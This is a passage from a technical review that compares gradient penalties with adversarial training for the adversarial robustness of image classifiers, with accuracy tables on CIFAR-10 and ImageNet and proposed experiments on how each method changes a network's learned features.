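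This improvement requires a search around x for the largest error, so the method no longer relies on clean points alone. The search can be short, however. On ImageNet, Qin and colleagues used two steps for their method and 30 for adversarial training, and training took 7 hours instead of 36. In a test on 1,000 images, their ResNet-152 classified 47.0% correctly under a strong attack with a radius of 4/255, compared with 39.7% after adversarial training.

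The gap term, γ, was effective even without a gradient penalty. A CIFAR-10 network trained with γ as the only penalty and two search steps kept 44.5% accuracy under the strongest attack tested. A network adversarially trained with two-step PGD had 0.0% accuracy, and its loss surface was extremely nonlinear near the training images.

Qin and colleagues also retested CURE. Their strongest attack tries each wrong class as a target. The table shows results for WideResNets with a smooth activation on CIFAR-10, at a radius of 8/255:

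| Training method | Clean accuracy | Weak attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.1% | 56.8% | 48.8% |
| CURE | 84.3% | 48.6% | 45.4% |
| Local linearity penalty | 86.8% | 54.2% | 51.1% |

CURE trails adversarial training by eight points under the weak attack, but by about three under the strongest. The local linearity penalty moves from second place under the weak attack to first under the strongest. Small differences between training methods therefore mean little unless the attack is strong.

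### When adversarial training is a penalty

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) prove in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* that one version of adversarial training is equivalent to a penalty on the Jacobian J, the matrix of derivatives of every class score with respect to every input value. When perturbations and distances between scores are both measured in the ℓ₂ norm, the penalty is the largest factor by which J can stretch a vector.

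Their Theorem 1 assumes that no ReLU neuron switches on or off anywhere within the attack radius, that the attack maximises the distance between the clean and perturbed class scores, and that the attack's step size tends to infinity. These conditions exclude the switched-off neuron in the earlier example.

Even then, the equivalent penalty differs from an input-gradient penalty. The loss gradient measures sensitivity for one combination of class scores, whereas an iterative attack can search for the most sensitive combination. Roth and colleagues say this is why gradient penalties and FGM do not protect sufficiently against iterative attacks. The objection does not apply to Allen-Zhu and Li's two-class network. That network has only one output, so its Jacobian has a single row and both penalties measure the length of the same gradient.

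In CIFAR-10 experiments, the Jacobian penalty and adversarial training gave equally robust networks at matched clean accuracy. A penalty on the size of each layer's weight matrix gave little robustness. The main tests used a 10-step attack, and Roth and colleagues report that more steps did not change their conclusions. However, these experiments don't clearly test measurements at clean points, because the version of the penalty they found more stable compares the scores at x with those at x + εv, where v is the most sensitive direction. It can therefore respond to neurons that switch on or off between those two points. This version also takes as much computation as adversarial training.

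*Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation* (2025) uses the theorem to motivate another penalty, which applies to the class score most sensitive to the input.

### Clean-image gradients on ImageNet

In 2019, *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* reported that a gradient penalty was competitive with adversarial training, and that training ImageNet models with it took 33 hours on four consumer graphics cards. But in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024), Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba concluded that no earlier gradient penalty had been competitive on ImageNet. They attributed much of this shortfall to activation functions.

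They trained a Swin Transformer, a modern image network with smooth activations, on clean images with a penalty on the ℓ₁ norm of the loss gradient. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was close to that of a network adversarially trained with three-step PGD:

| ℓ∞ attack radius | Gradient penalty | Adversarial training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 72.04% | 72.46% | 0.42 points |
| 2/255 | 66.20% | 67.38% | 1.18 points |
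| 4/255 | 51.58% | 56.12% | 4.54 points |

Clean accuracy was 77.8% with the penalty and 77.2% with adversarial training, and the penalty needed about 60% as much computation. The gap in the table widens with the radius, as the first-order estimate predicts. But the adversarially trained network was trained at a radius of 4/255, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues note that using a smaller radius might have widened the gaps in the first two rows.

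Weak attacks are unlikely to explain the result. AutoAttack includes a method that does not use gradients, and doubling the number of steps in its other attacks raised their success rate by only 0.02 points. Adversarial examples made for the adversarially trained network were less effective against the penalised network than examples made for the penalised network itself.

To test the role of smoothness, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues replaced the ReLUs in a pre-trained ResNet-50 with GELU or SiLU, another smooth activation. They then trained each version in both ways. At a radius of 4/255, the results were:

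| Activation | Gradient penalty: clean accuracy | Gradient penalty: AutoAttack | Adversarial training: clean accuracy | Adversarial training: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.9% | 6.8% | 59.5% | 31.6% |
| GELU | 60.3% | 30.0% | 59.3% | 32.6% |
| SiLU | 61.8% | 30.6% | 60.6% | 33.4% |

Smoothness matters a great deal for the penalty and very little for adversarial training. The example with one neuron suggests that hidden neurons switching on at nearby inputs would reduce only robust accuracy, but the ReLU network's clean accuracy collapsed as well. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suggest that gradient descent cannot reliably reduce the penalty in a ReLU network, because the penalised gradient jumps when a neuron switches.

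Their measurements on the smooth transformer fit the example better. At clean images, where the penalty measures sensitivity, the loss gradient had an average ℓ₂ length of 0.31 after either kind of training, and the curvature was almost the same. As they moved the images a short distance towards adversarial examples, the gradient and the curvature grew faster in the network trained with the penalty.

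Continuing from the adversarially trained network and applying the penalty at adversarially perturbed images raised accuracy from 56.1% to 56.5%. Because the network had already been adversarially trained, this does not show that applying the penalty at perturbed images would close the gap on its own. Adding random noise to the images before measuring the gradient raised accuracy by only 0.4 points.

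The comparison on CIFAR-10 gave a similar result. At a radius of 8/255, a ResNet-18 variant reached 39.6% under AutoAttack with the gradient penalty and 42.1% with adversarial training. Its clean accuracy was 77.7% with the penalty and 69.8% with adversarial training.

### Later tests of radius and smoothness

Newer experiments also suggest that measurements at clean points are most useful for small perturbations. In *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, Johnson and Rim (2026) calculate a few sensitive input directions from the pattern of active ReLU neurons and penalise the network's response along them. They never compute an input gradient or search for a perturbation. On MNIST, tested with AutoAttack, their networks matched three-step PGD training for ℓ₂ perturbations of up to 2% of an image's ℓ₂ norm, and 40-step training up to 1.2%. Adversarial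 training was better at larger radii. Johnson and Rim explain that their approximation stops describing the network once a perturbation changes which neurons are active. Their results also show that a local penalty can work with ReLU and does not always need a smooth activation, at least for small perturbations of digits.

Adversarial training can fail at larger radii too if its attack uses only the gradient at the clean image. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports results for a WideResNet trained with FGSM on CIFAR-10. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 74.7% at a radius of 2/255 and 61.6% at 4/255, but zero at 8/255, although clean accuracy was still 84.9%. Gradient penalties may be less prone to this collapse. On ImageNet, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues saw the collapse when training with FGSM attacks from random starting points, but not with their penalty.

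In *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with activations of varying sharpness. Accuracy under AutoAttack was highest when the activation's largest second derivative was between 4 and 10, so more smoothness did not always help. By their formula, this value is only 0.5 for SiLU, which worked well with the gradient penalty, so the best activation for adversarial training is considerably sharper than SiLU. They trained only one network for each setting and did not test gradient penalties.

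In principle, a network could make its gradient zero at every training point, as in the example with one neuron. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) looked for such solutions by combining adversarial training on 1,000 MNIST images with weight decay and a Jacobian penalty. The solutions appeared only when the penalty was very strong, and the resulting classifiers performed worse. A moderate penalty may therefore rarely produce them, although the adversarial examples could also have helped prevent them here.

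### Comparing the features themselves

None of these experiments tracks individual neurons to see whether a gradient penalty and adversarial training remove the same part of their weights. Roth and colleagues come closest, finding that both their Jacobian penalty and adversarial training made the pattern of active neurons more stable around test images, but not around random inputs. However, two networks can be equally stable in this way while responding to different patterns in the input.

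Gradient penalties and adversarial training produce similar but not identical input gradients. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) shows image-like gradients for CIFAR-10 networks trained with a gradient penalty, PGD or randomized smoothing. In Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' transformers, the strength of the loss gradient had a correlation of 0.57 with image edges after either the penalty or adversarial training. But adversarial training produced more gradient values very close to zero, mainly in the green colour channel, and giving that channel a larger penalty did not help. Similar gradients could also come from different neurons, because an input gradient sums the contributions of many neurons.

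A decisive test could use synthetic data from the sparse coding model, where the dictionary is known. After clean training, the ratio (wᵢ·Mₗ)/(wᵢ·Mⱼ) for a neuron whose dominant pattern is Mⱼ should be about k/d. Researchers could then continue training with either a gradient penalty or adversarial examples and measure the ratio again. By the calculation above, it should fall in both cases. If the gradient at clean points shrinks but the individual ratios do not fall, the penalty has made the mixtures cancel without purifying the neurons. Repeating the test with trainable thresholds, larger radii and different activations would show when switching neurons begin to matter.

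To test this on photographs, one could take three copies of a clean-trained network and train them further for the same number of steps, one on clean images, one with a gradient penalty and one adversarially. Allen-Zhu and Li's similarity measure would show how far each neuron's weights rotate, but not which components they lose. It would be more informative to subtract each neuron's change in the clean copy from its change in each of the other two, then measure how similar the two results are.

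A second comparison could use the networks' activations on pairs of clean and attacked images. *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) uses such pairs to follow how representations change during training. Counting the neurons that switch on or off within each pair would test the explanation for the gap at larger radii. If the penalty and adversarial training change the weights in the same directions, but more neurons switch in the penalised network, then the penalty has removed the same components as adversarial training without controlling the network's response to larger perturbations. If the weight changes point in different directions even at small radii, the networks have learned different things despite their similar robust accuracy.
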